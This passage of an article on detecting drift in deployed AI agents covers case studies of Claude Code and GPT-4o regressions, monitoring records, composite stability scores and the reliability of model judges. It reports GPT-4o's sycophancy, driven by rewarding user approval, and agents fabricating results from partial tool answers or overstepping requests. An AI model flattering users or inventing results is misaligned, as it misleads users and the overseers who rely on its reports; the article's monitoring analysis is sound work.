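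A broader benchmark detected the loss of quality from the length limit, but only after release. A benchmark could also have detected the lost reasoning if it had simulated an hour's pause, used the product as customers received it and checked what remained in the model's context. One complete trace might have been enough to find that bug, because an engineer could have compared successive model calls and seen the reasoning disappear. Reading more traces would have shown that the length limit shortened messages, but it probably would not have revealed a 3% loss of quality.

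Live monitoring could have detected the lost reasoning because it raised costs. Anthropic could have compared sessions that resumed after an hour with those that never paused, and found repeated cache misses in the resumed sessions. It is less clear that a monitor would have caught the length limit in the four days it was in place, since that would have required a good measure of whether the code was correct.

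Anthropic has promised to have more employees use the exact public version, to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it edits the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually.

Some outsiders already benchmark the live product. In January 2026, users discussed a tracker that appeared to run 50 software repair tasks once a day. Thariq, from the Claude Code team, replied that a harness fault was introduced on January 26 and that the team rolled it back on January 28. The exchange doesn't establish that the fault lowered the tracker's score. A SWE-bench co-author, whose benchmark supplied the tasks, said 50 a day were too few and recommended 300, run five or ten times a day. With 50 tasks, the margin of error on a single day's score can reach 14 percentage points either way.

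### Laurenzo's audit of the logs

Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, filed a complaint about Claude Code on GitHub in early April 2026, before Anthropic published its explanation. She wrote that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. Her evidence was an audit of 6,852 session files. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an engineering blog post that compares the audit with Anthropic's account, reports that Ben Vanik analyzed the data. Vanik also posted the original text, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude wrote that text from his data, so its explanations should be read with caution, but most of its measurements are simple counts of what the agent did.

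The files contain 234,760 tool calls from four programming projects between January 30 and April 1:

| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it can easily break the surrounding code. The agent sometimes made such edits even in the first period, so the change became visible only when Vanik compared the logs across weeks. He could detect it without knowing which edits were correct. The growing number of interruptions suggests that the new behaviour was also worse.

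The timing does not fully fit Anthropic's account. Files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week, before Anthropic's earliest listed change on March 4. The audit ended on April 1, so it covers less than a week of the lost reasoning and none of the length limit. InfoQ therefore overstates the match when it says the reported symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes.

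Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on the forum Hacker News) named another possible cause. When Opus 4.6 launched on February 9, Claude Code switched to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason. By the audit's estimate, the typical length of reasoning had fallen 67% by late February. Cherny suspected that the analysis was affected because Claude Code had begun to leave reasoning out of stored logs. But the omissions in Vanik's files began on March 5, so they can't explain the February estimate.

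The audit's baseline is weak, however. The percentages imply only about 1,160 edits in the first period, compared with about 14,900 in the third. The agent read 21.8 files per edit in the first week and 6.3 in the second, so the ratio fell steeply before the switch to adaptive thinking. Agents may read more when they start work on unfamiliar code, but Vanik no longer had the detailed January logs that could have shown whether this explained the drop. In early March he also began running five to ten or more sessions at a time, up from at most three. That change came too late to explain the fall in February, but it complicates every later comparison.

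One widely repeated figure is weak evidence of a decline. A script that stopped the agent from giving up early or asking needless permission fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. Vanik built the script in response to these problems and added each trigger phrase after a specific incident, so the earlier zero is not a fair baseline.

Cherny later read five transcripts from another user and found no reasoning on the turns where the model had made up facts, such as a version number. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. The sessions had used high effort, so the lower default could not explain the errors. The transcripts suggested a mechanism that Vanik's weekly counts could not have revealed. However, the fall in February still has no confirmed cause. Anthropic's final account does not list adaptive thinking among the causes, and *Thinking Depth Regression* points out that the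 lost-reasoning bug might have looked the same from outside.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

The third episode involved ChatGPT, which is a chat system, not an agent. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained right away that it flattered them absurdly. This eagerness to please is usually called sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model answered that it "has potential". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

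Before release, the update's scores on OpenAI's benchmarks generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares them with the rest, people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the positive results and released it.

The accounts differ on how specific that warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss the problem.

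The cause lay in the model's training, which partly involves scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage and restored an earlier version of the model over the next day or so. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavioural problems block a release.

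A better benchmark would probably have caught this decline, and building one was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, also faults the company in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* for not having run the right tests. Testers hardly needed a larger sample of conversations, because the flattery was common and easy to see, and they had sensed it in their own chats. But they had no count of it to weigh against the A/B results.

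Live monitoring failed at first because OpenAI's A/B test measured real users' approval and return visits, which flattery can increase. A larger test of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. After the full release, OpenAI saw the problem clearly within two days by watching usage and reading feedback.

The choice of baseline also mattered. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which it describes as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this included the March version. In March, Altman and other executives had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. A monitor that compared the April update with the March version would have missed any part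 of the decline that had already happened.

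## Which quantities a monitor has to record

A monitor can detect a change only in something it records. In the definition of quality used above, drift can begin in the tasks, the agent, its surroundings or the standard for a correct action, and no single measurement covers all four. To catch drift wherever it begins, the refund shop needs about six kinds of record:

| Record | Changes it can reveal | Changes it can miss |
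|---|---|---|
| Configuration: versions of the model, prompt, tools and refund policy | Edits made by the shop, announced updates | A supplier's change under the same version name |
| Task mix: type, language and channel of each request | A rush of lost parcels | A decline on the usual requests |
| Tool health: complete, partial and failed answers, delays, age of the data | Missing fields, stale copies | Wrong values that look normal |
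| Behaviour: which tools, in what order, at what cost | A skipped order lookup, growing numbers of retries | A wrong refund reached by the usual steps |
| Outcomes: double refunds, disputes, customers who write again | Harm to customers or the shop, whatever the cause | Harm that nobody has reported yet |
| Human corrections | Work that employees judged wrong | Errors that employees overlook |

The records are more useful together. If the order tool returns more partial answers on Tuesday and double refunds increase on Wednesday, the partial answers are a likely cause of the increase.

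### Configuration and task mix

The shop should record which version of each component the agent used in every run. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes such a record for banks. The record lists the model's name, supplier and version, the agent's tools, and the other systems the agent depends on. It also includes a hash of the system prompt, a short code that changes if anyone edits even one character. The shop should add the version of its refund policy, so that nobody mistakes the effects of a shorter return deadline for a decline in the agent's performance.

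A list of intended settings can be wrong. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu operates. One of the assistant's daily jobs had passed its tests and was registered as active, but it never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler. The shop should therefore compute the hash from the prompt that the harness sends to the model, rather than from the file that is supposed to contain it.

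Even an accurate record leaves out some changes by suppliers. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent test requests to 59 tools from 16 public servers over eleven weeks. Seven of the tools changed their answers while their version numbers stayed the same. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) applies a similar method to rented models. It sends a fixed set of prompts at intervals and compares the distribution of the answers, so it can detect a change without knowing which answers are correct. Like any fixed test, it covers only the behavior that its prompts exercise.

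*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) has the best evidence from a live agent, one that interviews job applicants by voice and video. Reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews between March and August 2026. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for differences between reviewers, the largest jump in the average score came in late May, about seven weeks after the last logged release. Nothing in the company's change log explained it. Someone may have changed a setting outside the code repository, the supplier may have updated the model without changing its name, or different people may have applied for jobs.

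Zhang and Esposito could not check the last explanation, because the recordings did not include any information about the job or the candidate. Separate records show that the mix of jobs and candidates was changing. Software roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but 44% for jobs posted in August. The company had both the scores and the job data, but no identifier to link them.

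The refund shop can avoid this problem by labelling each request when it arrives and storing the label with the trace. It shouldn't use the agent's own model to assign the labels, because a model update could then change the labels and the shop would conclude that its customers had changed.

### Tools that return part of an answer

Monitoring software usually counts tool calls that fail, but it also needs a separate count of calls that only appear to succeed. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent failure as a response with a success status whose content doesn't answer the request. In the shop, for example, the order tool might return an order without its refund history.

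Agents handle partial or corrupted tool results badly. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents given partial data made up a result up to 38% of the time, but when a tool refused outright, they tended to report honestly that the data was unavailable. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that agents overlooked silently corrupted results in 41% of trials. One reason, according to *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), is that an error message usually stops the agent, while a partial result stays in the context, where the agent can use it in later steps.

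In an extreme case from Wu's assistant, a formatting error caused a series of failed requests, and a logging fault saved the error messages where the assistant's notes should have been. The model turned them into an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant sent out as a routine digest.

Counting partial answers requires a definition of a complete one. For the order tool, the rules might require that the order number match the request, that the refund history be present and that the record be less than a minute old. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) learns such rules from normal runs or takes them from the tools' published descriptions. Rules from the descriptions alone achieved much of the benefit but raised more alarms. The work on harness enforcement estimates the false alarm rate of a learned rule as $1/(n+2)$ if the rule held in all of $n$ clean examples.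 A rule that held in all of 98 examples would have an estimated rate of 1%.

No such rule would catch the case of the father and son who share a name, because the father's record is complete and current. To catch it, the tool would also have to report how many customers matched the search.

The monitor has to record whether it is working itself. In the longest failure in Wu's collection, a backup failed for 60 days. The operating system was blocking the backup and some of the programs Wu used to investigate it. Those programs returned nothing, and the log recorded the empty result as normal. In another case, 67 automatic checks passed for months without running any code. The monitor should therefore show a missing measurement as missing, never as zero errors.

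### Behaviour and its cost

Behaviour is the easiest of the six quantities to record, because every run produces data immediately and nobody has to know the right answer. MI9, the framework from Wang and colleagues that keeps a baseline for each goal, records internal steps such as setting a goal or reading memory, actions such as tool calls, and exchanges with people or other agents. Some harnesses expose little beyond the actions. For quantities like response time, MI9 uses a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks recent and baseline values together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher.

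Another approach reduces each trace to a short list of numbers. *AgentAssay* (2026) calls this list a behavioural fingerprint and includes in it the distribution of tool calls, the depth of reasoning and the structure of the output. The wording of an agent's answers changes on every run, but these numbers should change much less, so a shift in their average is easier to see.

The same record should include the number of calls, the tokens used and the time per finished request. These rise when an agent has to repair its own mistakes, even though it can still pass every test.

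All these measures, like MI9's comparison with a baseline, detect change without showing whether it is harmful. They also miss an agent that takes its usual steps but pays the wrong person.

### Outcomes and human corrections

Outcomes reveal harm more directly, though often late. Judging them when the right answer is unknown is a separate problem, but even a simple count can hide an improvement when usage grows. At the interview company, the number of support tickets about interviews stayed roughly flat from May to September, while the number of interviews and the number of tickets about technical issues both grew. The number of interview tickets per interview therefore fell by 7% a month, and the ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets fell by about 10% a month.

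The ticket record began on May 4, weeks after critical failures in the interviews had started rising, so Zhang and Esposito had no tickets from before the rise to compare with. The number of complaints also depends on how readily customers complain. If the refund shop attracts customers who are more patient, disputes per order will fall even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

Human corrections come sooner, and people notice errors that nobody wrote a check for. Wu estimates that someone reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of its silent failures, while most of its 4,286 software tests and 827 governance checks kept passing. The comparison is biased against the tests because Wu's list contains only failures they had missed, but it still shows that a reader can find errors that a large set of automatic checks does not cover.

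But a correction rate depends on the people checking the work as well as on the agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised a coding agent on tasks with hidden defects. They resolved 27.8% of the tasks in the first round and 51.4% in the second, when they checked more carefully. A company whose corrections nearly doubled might blame the agent, even though its employees had become better at finding mistakes.

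People can also become less careful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who have to confirm every action stop paying attention to what they confirm. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that 59.4% of the code written by agents ended up in users' commits, rising to 65.0% in sessions where users left the coding to the agent. The higher share may mean that the code was better or that nobody looked closely.

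Some errors are also easier to correct than others. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions, in which developers took over most often when the agent had done more than they asked (13.3% of such episodes), probably because undoing the extra work was easier than explaining what to undo. So the shop should record how many runs its employees examined, how closely they examined them, and how many they corrected. Reviewing a small random sample every week would give a steadier rate than counting corrections made in passing.

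### Pandey's PAEF

Pandey proposes turning records like these into scores with the Production Agentic Evaluation Framework (PAEF), which covers tool health, the variety of outputs, the spread of early mistakes, the validity of explanations, and agreement between channels. The shop could use the last score to check whether the same request gets a refund by email and a refusal by chat.

The measure of tool health starts from the partial response rate,

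$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\text{tool calls with a partial answer}}{\text{all tool calls}},\qquad S_{\text{tool}}=1-\text{PRR}\,\bigl(1+\max(\rho,0)\bigr).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between slow tool responses and falls in decision quality. In Pandey's experiment, the partial rate rose from 4% to 58% over four stages and the score fell from 0.94 to 0.11, while accuracy fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. These scores fit the formula if $\rho$ was between 0.50 and 0.70, but the paper doesn't report $\rho$. To calculate it, the shop would already need a measure of decision quality. Without one, it can still use the partial rate alone.

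A monitor should record the rate separately for each tool. In the experiment, PAEF raised a flag once the overall rate passed 20%. If the refund-history tool received 15% of all calls and every one of its answers became partial, the overall rate would reach only 15% and PAEF would not raise a flag.

For variety, Pandey uses normalized entropy. If a share $p_k$ of the outputs falls in category $k$, out of $K$ categories, then

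$$H=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k.$$

The value is 1 when all categories are equally common and 0 when every output is the same. In the shop, the categories could be refund, exchange, repair, refusal and so on, and a fall would suggest that the agent had begun to treat everyone alike. Pandey generated five weeks of 100 outputs each. The last column below recalculates the entropy with $K$ fixed at 20, on the assumption that Pandey's program had used only the categories still present:

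| Week | Categories | Accuracy | Published entropy | Entropy with $K=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.965 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.979 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.900 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.973 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.867 | 0.32 |

The published value for week 4 is almost as high as in the healthy weeks, although 12 of the 20 categories have disappeared. With $K=20$, eight categories can reach at most $\log 8/\log 20=0.69$, so the program must have used a smaller $K$. The week 5 value supports this. The largest of that week's three categories had a weight of 60%, and if the other two shared the rest equally, dividing the entropy by $\log 3$ gives 0.865, close to the published 0.867. The measure is sound, but the shop has to fix the list of categories in advance. Otherwise the value will rise again once the missing categories are permanently gone.

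Pandey's separate diversity score, the number of distinct categories divided by the number of outputs, did fall steadily, from 0.200 to 0.030. However, the score is comparable only between samples of the same size. A healthy week with 1,000 outputs in all 20 categories would score 0.020, lower than the collapsed week. Neither measure can show whether a fall is harmful. After a recall of faulty water bottles, for example, outputs would properly become less varied, because most requests would be alike and most of the right answers would be refunds.

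The experiment also can't support Pandey's main claim about entropy, that it falls one or two evaluation cycles before accuracy does. Pandey held accuracy between 0.86 and 0.88 by design, so accuracy had no later decline for entropy to precede. The flat accuracy is an assumption of the experiment, though the paper presents it as the key result.

The cascade score is meant to catch an early mistake that later steps build on. Each step $j$ has a confidence $c_j$ between 0 and 1. If a step before the last falls below a threshold, the score is the average confidence $\bar c$ minus half the average over the set $D$ of all the steps that follow:

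$$S_{\text{cascade}}=\bar c-0.5\cdot\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j\in D}c_j.$$

In one of Pandey's examples, the first of five steps has a confidence of 0.31 and the other four average 0.875, which gives an overall average of 0.762. The formula gives a score of $0.762-0.5\times0.875=0.32$, but the published score is 0.462. In all three failure examples, the published score is exactly the average minus 0.30, so the program apparently subtracts a fixed penalty, and anyone who implements the formula will get different scores.

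A bigger problem is that the score would miss the kind of case that inspired it. In Pandey's account of the mistaken client, the system chose the wrong record with high confidence, so no step would have fallen below the threshold and the score would have stayed high. The formula can also penalize good work. If the refund agent is unsure which customer is writing, asks for the order number and then proceeds with justified confidence, its score falls because the later steps are confident.

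Pandey tested four of the seven failure types in controlled experiments and acknowledges that all of them used synthetic traces rather than production data. The partial response rate and a corrected entropy are still worth recording because they respond to the faults they were designed to detect, but nobody has shown how often they would raise false alarms in a real system.

### The Agent Stability Index

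*Agent Drift*, by Abhishek Rath, goes further and combines everything into a single number. The Agent Stability Index has 12 components in four groups:

| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs for equivalent inputs; stability of the reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of calls; values passed to the tools |
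| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; messages needed per handoff; adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Stability of output length; new types of error; rate of human intervention |

Rath scales every component from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability, takes the average within each group ($\bar C$, $\bar T$, $\bar I$ and $\bar B$, in the order of the table) and adds the groups by weight:

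$$\text{ASI}=0.30\,\bar C+0.25\,\bar T+0.25\,\bar I+0.20\,\bar B.$$

The monitor calculates the index over 50 interactions at a time and reports drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows. The baseline is only the first 20 interactions. A tool that the agent uses in 5% of interactions has a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of never appearing in the baseline, and its first normal use would then look like new behaviour.

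The paper also doesn't explain how to scale the index's components. Several are distances or test statistics with no upper limit, so two teams could compute different indexes from the same data. A quarter of the index's weight goes to coordination between agents, which doesn't apply when a team runs only one agent.

Rath reports that task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones, but both figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows, not from real agents. This is easy to miss because Rath writes in the limitations section that the data "derives from enterprise applications in financial services" and mentions observation windows of 18 months, although the methods section describes simulated workflows and simulated time. The significance tests show only that the simulation produces different results under different settings.

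Even with perfect data, the index could hide a serious fault. Each tool measure contributes a third of 0.25, or 0.083. Suppose the refund agent belongs to a team whose index starts at 0.94, the usual starting value in Rath's simulation. The agent then stops looking up orders before it pays, and the measure for the order of calls falls from 1 to 0. The index becomes

$$0.94-0.083=0.857,$$

well above 0.75, so no alarm sounds. If the choice of tools also fell from 1 to 0, the index would still be 0.773. Rath calls the rate of human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator" but gives it a weight of only 0.067. Employees could have to correct every run, and the index would drop to 0.873.

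Changing the weights would not solve the problem, because any average lets a gain in one component offset a loss in another. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines its drift score as 0.6 times the weighted share of broken rules plus 0.4 times the divergence between the current and baseline mix of actions. An agent that always breaks one of ten equally important rules, with no change in its mix of actions, scores 0.06. An agent that obeys all ten rules but whose mix of actions diverges from the baseline by 0.15 also scores 0.06.

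### Composite scores in production

Nobody seems to have published a test of PAEF or Rath's Agent Stability Index on a live agent. The closest example is the interview company's stability index, which is also a composite and averages nine aspects of each interview. It differs from Rath's index but has the same weakness.

The company released a new version of the agent on April 12. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches of interviews after the release with the two before. The index rose by 0.20 standard deviations, mostly because conversations were better structured. The rate of critical failures, such as dropped sessions or sound out of sync with the picture, rose by 4.7 percentage points. Anyone who followed only the index would have called the release an improvement. The comparison is rough because it rests on only four batches, and a fault in the recording software may have caused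 some of the apparent failures.

The index missed a clearer decline, which occurred in a test version of the agent and never affected real candidates. Reviewers gave each interview an overall mark from 1 to 10, and the average fell from 8.5 in the four weeks before the decline to 3.9 at its lowest point. The nine technical scores and the index barely moved. The checklist did not cover what the reviewers disliked, so looking at the nine scores separately would not have helped either. The company learned of the problem only because the form also asked for an overall mark.

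Zhang and Esposito advise companies to report each of the nine aspects separately ("Report families, not indices"). But the more measures a company tracks, the more of them will appear to change by chance. Five of the nine aspects showed a significant trend when tested alone, but only one did after the strictest correction for multiple tests. A composite fixed in advance avoids that problem, and Zhang and Esposito still use theirs as a summary. The refund shop could do the same in its monthly report, as long as its alarms depend on individual measures, so that a double refund triggers an alarm even when the average looks good.

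## Judging runs when the right answer is late or unknown

A double refund shows up in the payment system the same day, but most of the refund agent's mistakes do not. If the agent refunds a bottle that never leaked, the shop may find out three weeks later, when the bottle reaches the warehouse. If it denies a refund to a customer who was entitled to one, someone who knows the policy has to read the case to catch the mistake. If it offers a replacement where a refund would also have been reasonable, there may be no single right answer.

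The NIST report by Rao and colleagues lists the lack of "ground truth", or known right answers, as one of the main barriers to monitoring. In April and May 2025 they held workshops with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks, and excerpts from the 87 papers, by type of monitoring and type of difficulty. The report records what practitioners find hard, but it doesn't measure how common each difficulty is. Its literature search ended in June 2025.

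Participants said they lacked good reference data, asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Without right answers, the shop can't set a quality baseline, and without a baseline it can't measure how large a deviation is. Participants also asked what happens to drift monitoring when a team acts quickly on its results. If the shop edits the prompt after every bad week, no configuration lasts long enough to provide a baseline.

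### Waiting for outcomes

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its outcome the "blind period". In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first month of a public set of 590,540 transactions, altered the later months in known ways, and tested whether three measures that need no outcomes could detect the changes. The measures tracked the inputs, the model's scores and its uncertainty. They detected the change in every period when the inputs had shifted, but never when the inputs stayed the same and different transactions became fraudulent.

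Better statistics would not have helped, because a fixed model gives the same scores, with the same confidence, to inputs that look the same. The monitor therefore receives identical data whether or not the right answers have changed. The refund shop would have this problem if people with intact bottles learned to write exactly like people with leaking ones. Requests, tool calls and refunds would look like last month's, and only the returned bottles would reveal the fraud. But the refund agent is not a fixed model, and drift that begins in the agent itself often changes its behaviour.

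Solozobov also scores the evidence from 0 to 1, based on how many outcomes are known, how old they are, and how reliable and representative the evidence is. A score below 0.5 counts as inadequate. By day 60 of a blind period, the score was 0.242 with the undetectable kind of drift, but even with no added drift it was only 0.418. Solozobov chose the weights and the cut-off, so the exact values mean little, but they illustrate how evidence can become inadequate simply because it ages.

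The shop can shorten the wait by extrapolating from early outcomes. Suppose 40% of the disputes over a week's refunds usually arrive within two weeks. If 12 have arrived by then, the shop can expect about 30 in total. This works only while customers complain at the same pace. If a new complaint button raises the early share to 60%, 12 early disputes imply a total of 20, but the shop would still estimate 30 and could wrongly conclude that disputes had increased.

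### Substitutes for the right answer

| Substitute | Typical delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample judged by experts | Days | Samples are small because expert time is expensive |
| Complaints and surveys | Days to weeks | Unhappy customers answer more often; others never notice the error |
| Human overrides | Minutes to days | The rate also changes with staff, workload and policy |
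| Delayed outcomes, such as disputes and returns | Weeks | The earliest ones may not be typical |
| Behavioural proxies, such as the share of requests refunded | None | They show a change without showing whether it is harmful |
| Model judge | Minutes | It makes errors, and it can change too |

The expert sample comes closest to the truth. If experts judge 200 randomly chosen runs and find 90% of them correct, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The shop would miss a small decline, but it would know that its number estimates the share of all runs that experts would judge correct.

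Complaints and overrides can catch some changes that leave no sign in the inputs, so Solozobov includes them among seven kinds of proxy. But they also depend on how readily people complain or step in, and participants in the NIST workshops expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. These signals are therefore more useful for deciding when to examine extra runs than for estimating quality.

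A model judge is the only substitute in the table that can give a verdict on every run within minutes. Its usefulness depends on how often it is right.

### How well model judges agree with people

The results vary widely. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a flight-booking agent obeyed policies such as getting the customer's confirmation before a change. In 207 instances that people also checked, a model judge reported violations in 77% and the people in 20%. The judge wrongly reported 121 violations and missed 4. The human reviewers agreed with one another almost perfectly, so ambiguous policies can't explain the gap. Mishra and colleagues rescored all their results with programmed rules.

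Programmed rules also did better than a model judge in *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of computer tasks for agents. On 120 completed tasks, a program that inspected the software's final state matched human verdicts 113 times, and the model judge matched them 95 times. The judge was given only part of the command-line activity and had to infer the rest. The refund shop should likewise use a program to check amounts, deadlines and duplicate payments, and use the judge only for questions that require reading, such as whether the agent explained a refusal properly.

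Careful design can make judges much better. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that one older judge passed at least 45% of failed web tasks and another passed at least 22%. The paper's own judge passed between 1% and 8%, and it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The paper attributes roughly half of the improvement to the rubric, the list of criteria for a good run. A model should write the rubric before it sees the run, because otherwise it tailors the criteria to what the agent did. Models also tend to add requirements nobody asked for.

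Rosset and colleagues also score the agent's conduct separately from the result. If the payment service is down, the refund agent can do everything right and the customer still gets no money. Separate scores help find the cause of drift, because if results get worse while conduct stays the same, the cause is probably in the agent's surroundings.

Agreement rates can make a useless judge look good. If 90% of refunds are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time and will never detect a decline. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

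$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.9 and kappa is 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges in 541,000 judgments and found that this kind of correction lowered agreement by 33 to 41 points for every one of them. Judges that repeated their own verdicts consistently were often strongly biased by the order in which they saw the answers. A judge's rank could also change by up to 14 places from one benchmark to another, so the shop has to test a judge on its own runs.

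### How a judge's errors distort a decline

Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct runs, $q_1$ the chance that the judge passes a correct run and $q_0$ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the share of runs that the judge will pass:

$$p=(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta+(1-q_0).$$

Suppose the refund agent's true success rate falls from 90% to 80%. At first, the judge passes 90% of correct runs and rejects 70% of wrong ones.

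| Situation | True quality | Correct runs passed | Wrong runs rejected | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 90% | 70% | 84% |
| The agent gets worse | 80% | 90% | 70% | 78% |
| The agent gets worse and the judge more lenient | 80% | 90% | 40% | 84% |
| The agent gets worse and the judge stricter | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Only the judge gets stricter | 90% | 80% | 70% | 75% |

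With an unchanged judge, the 10-point decline looks like 6 points. A more lenient judge hides it completely, and a stricter one makes it look like 14. In the last row, the score falls by 9 points although the agent is as good as before.

The factor $q_0+q_1-1$ is never greater than 1, so a judge with constant error rates can understate a decline but can't exaggerate it. The figures from Mishra and colleagues imply that their judge passed about 27% of compliant cases and caught about 90% of violations, which makes the factor 0.17. A 10-point decline in compliance would have lowered that judge's score by less than 2 points.

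If the shop knows the error rates, it can solve the equation for the true quality:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

For the second row, this gives $(0.78-0.30)/0.60=0.80$, as it should. But the shop has to estimate the error rates from human-labelled runs. With 200 random runs, of which 180 are correct, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of other runs. The experts' verdicts on those 200 runs alone give a margin of 4 points. Lee and colleagues find that a judge improves on human labels alone only for some combinations of error rates and true quality.

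The judge becomes more useful over time, because the shop can reuse those 200 labels every week. When the same judge scores two periods, its errors largely cancel, and a 6-point fall in the recorded score corresponds to a true fall of roughly 7 to 15 points. All of this assumes the judge's error rates stay the same. If the shop applied the old rates to the last row of the table, the "corrected" quality would be 75%, a 15-point decline, even though the agent had not changed.

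### When the judge itself changes

Judges, like agents, change when a supplier updates the model or someone edits the rubric. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested a common belief that newer judges are stricter by having old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals.

The new Qwen version was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. The two Gemma versions gave similar scores on average, but the newer one scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher. It was arguably the better judge because it separated sound proposals from flawed ones more clearly, but its scores were not comparable with the old ones. In a further test, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4.

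Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 trial calls on a fixed set of examples before relying on a new judge. If its scores have collapsed to one value, the operator should not use it. If it ranks the examples differently from the old judge, the operator should rescore the old material with the new judge or keep the old one. An adjustment is enough only if all the scores have moved together. The examples have to come from the operator's own field, because the Mistral version that failed on proposals worked normally on code reviews. Even examples from the right field may misstate the size of the change. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 examples and by 0.73 on the larger pool.

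That check works for a planned switch. To detect unannounced changes, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the current judge continually rescore a fixed set of human-labeled items, called anchors. Because the anchors stay the same, if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed. The refund shop could use 200 old conversations that its experts have already judged.

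Li monitored the live scores and the anchors separately. The method concludes that the judge has changed if the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the live monitor does, or within a set number of items after it. Li tested this on chatbot answers and summaries, not agent runs. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five live items, the method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 trials on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 trials on each kind of data.

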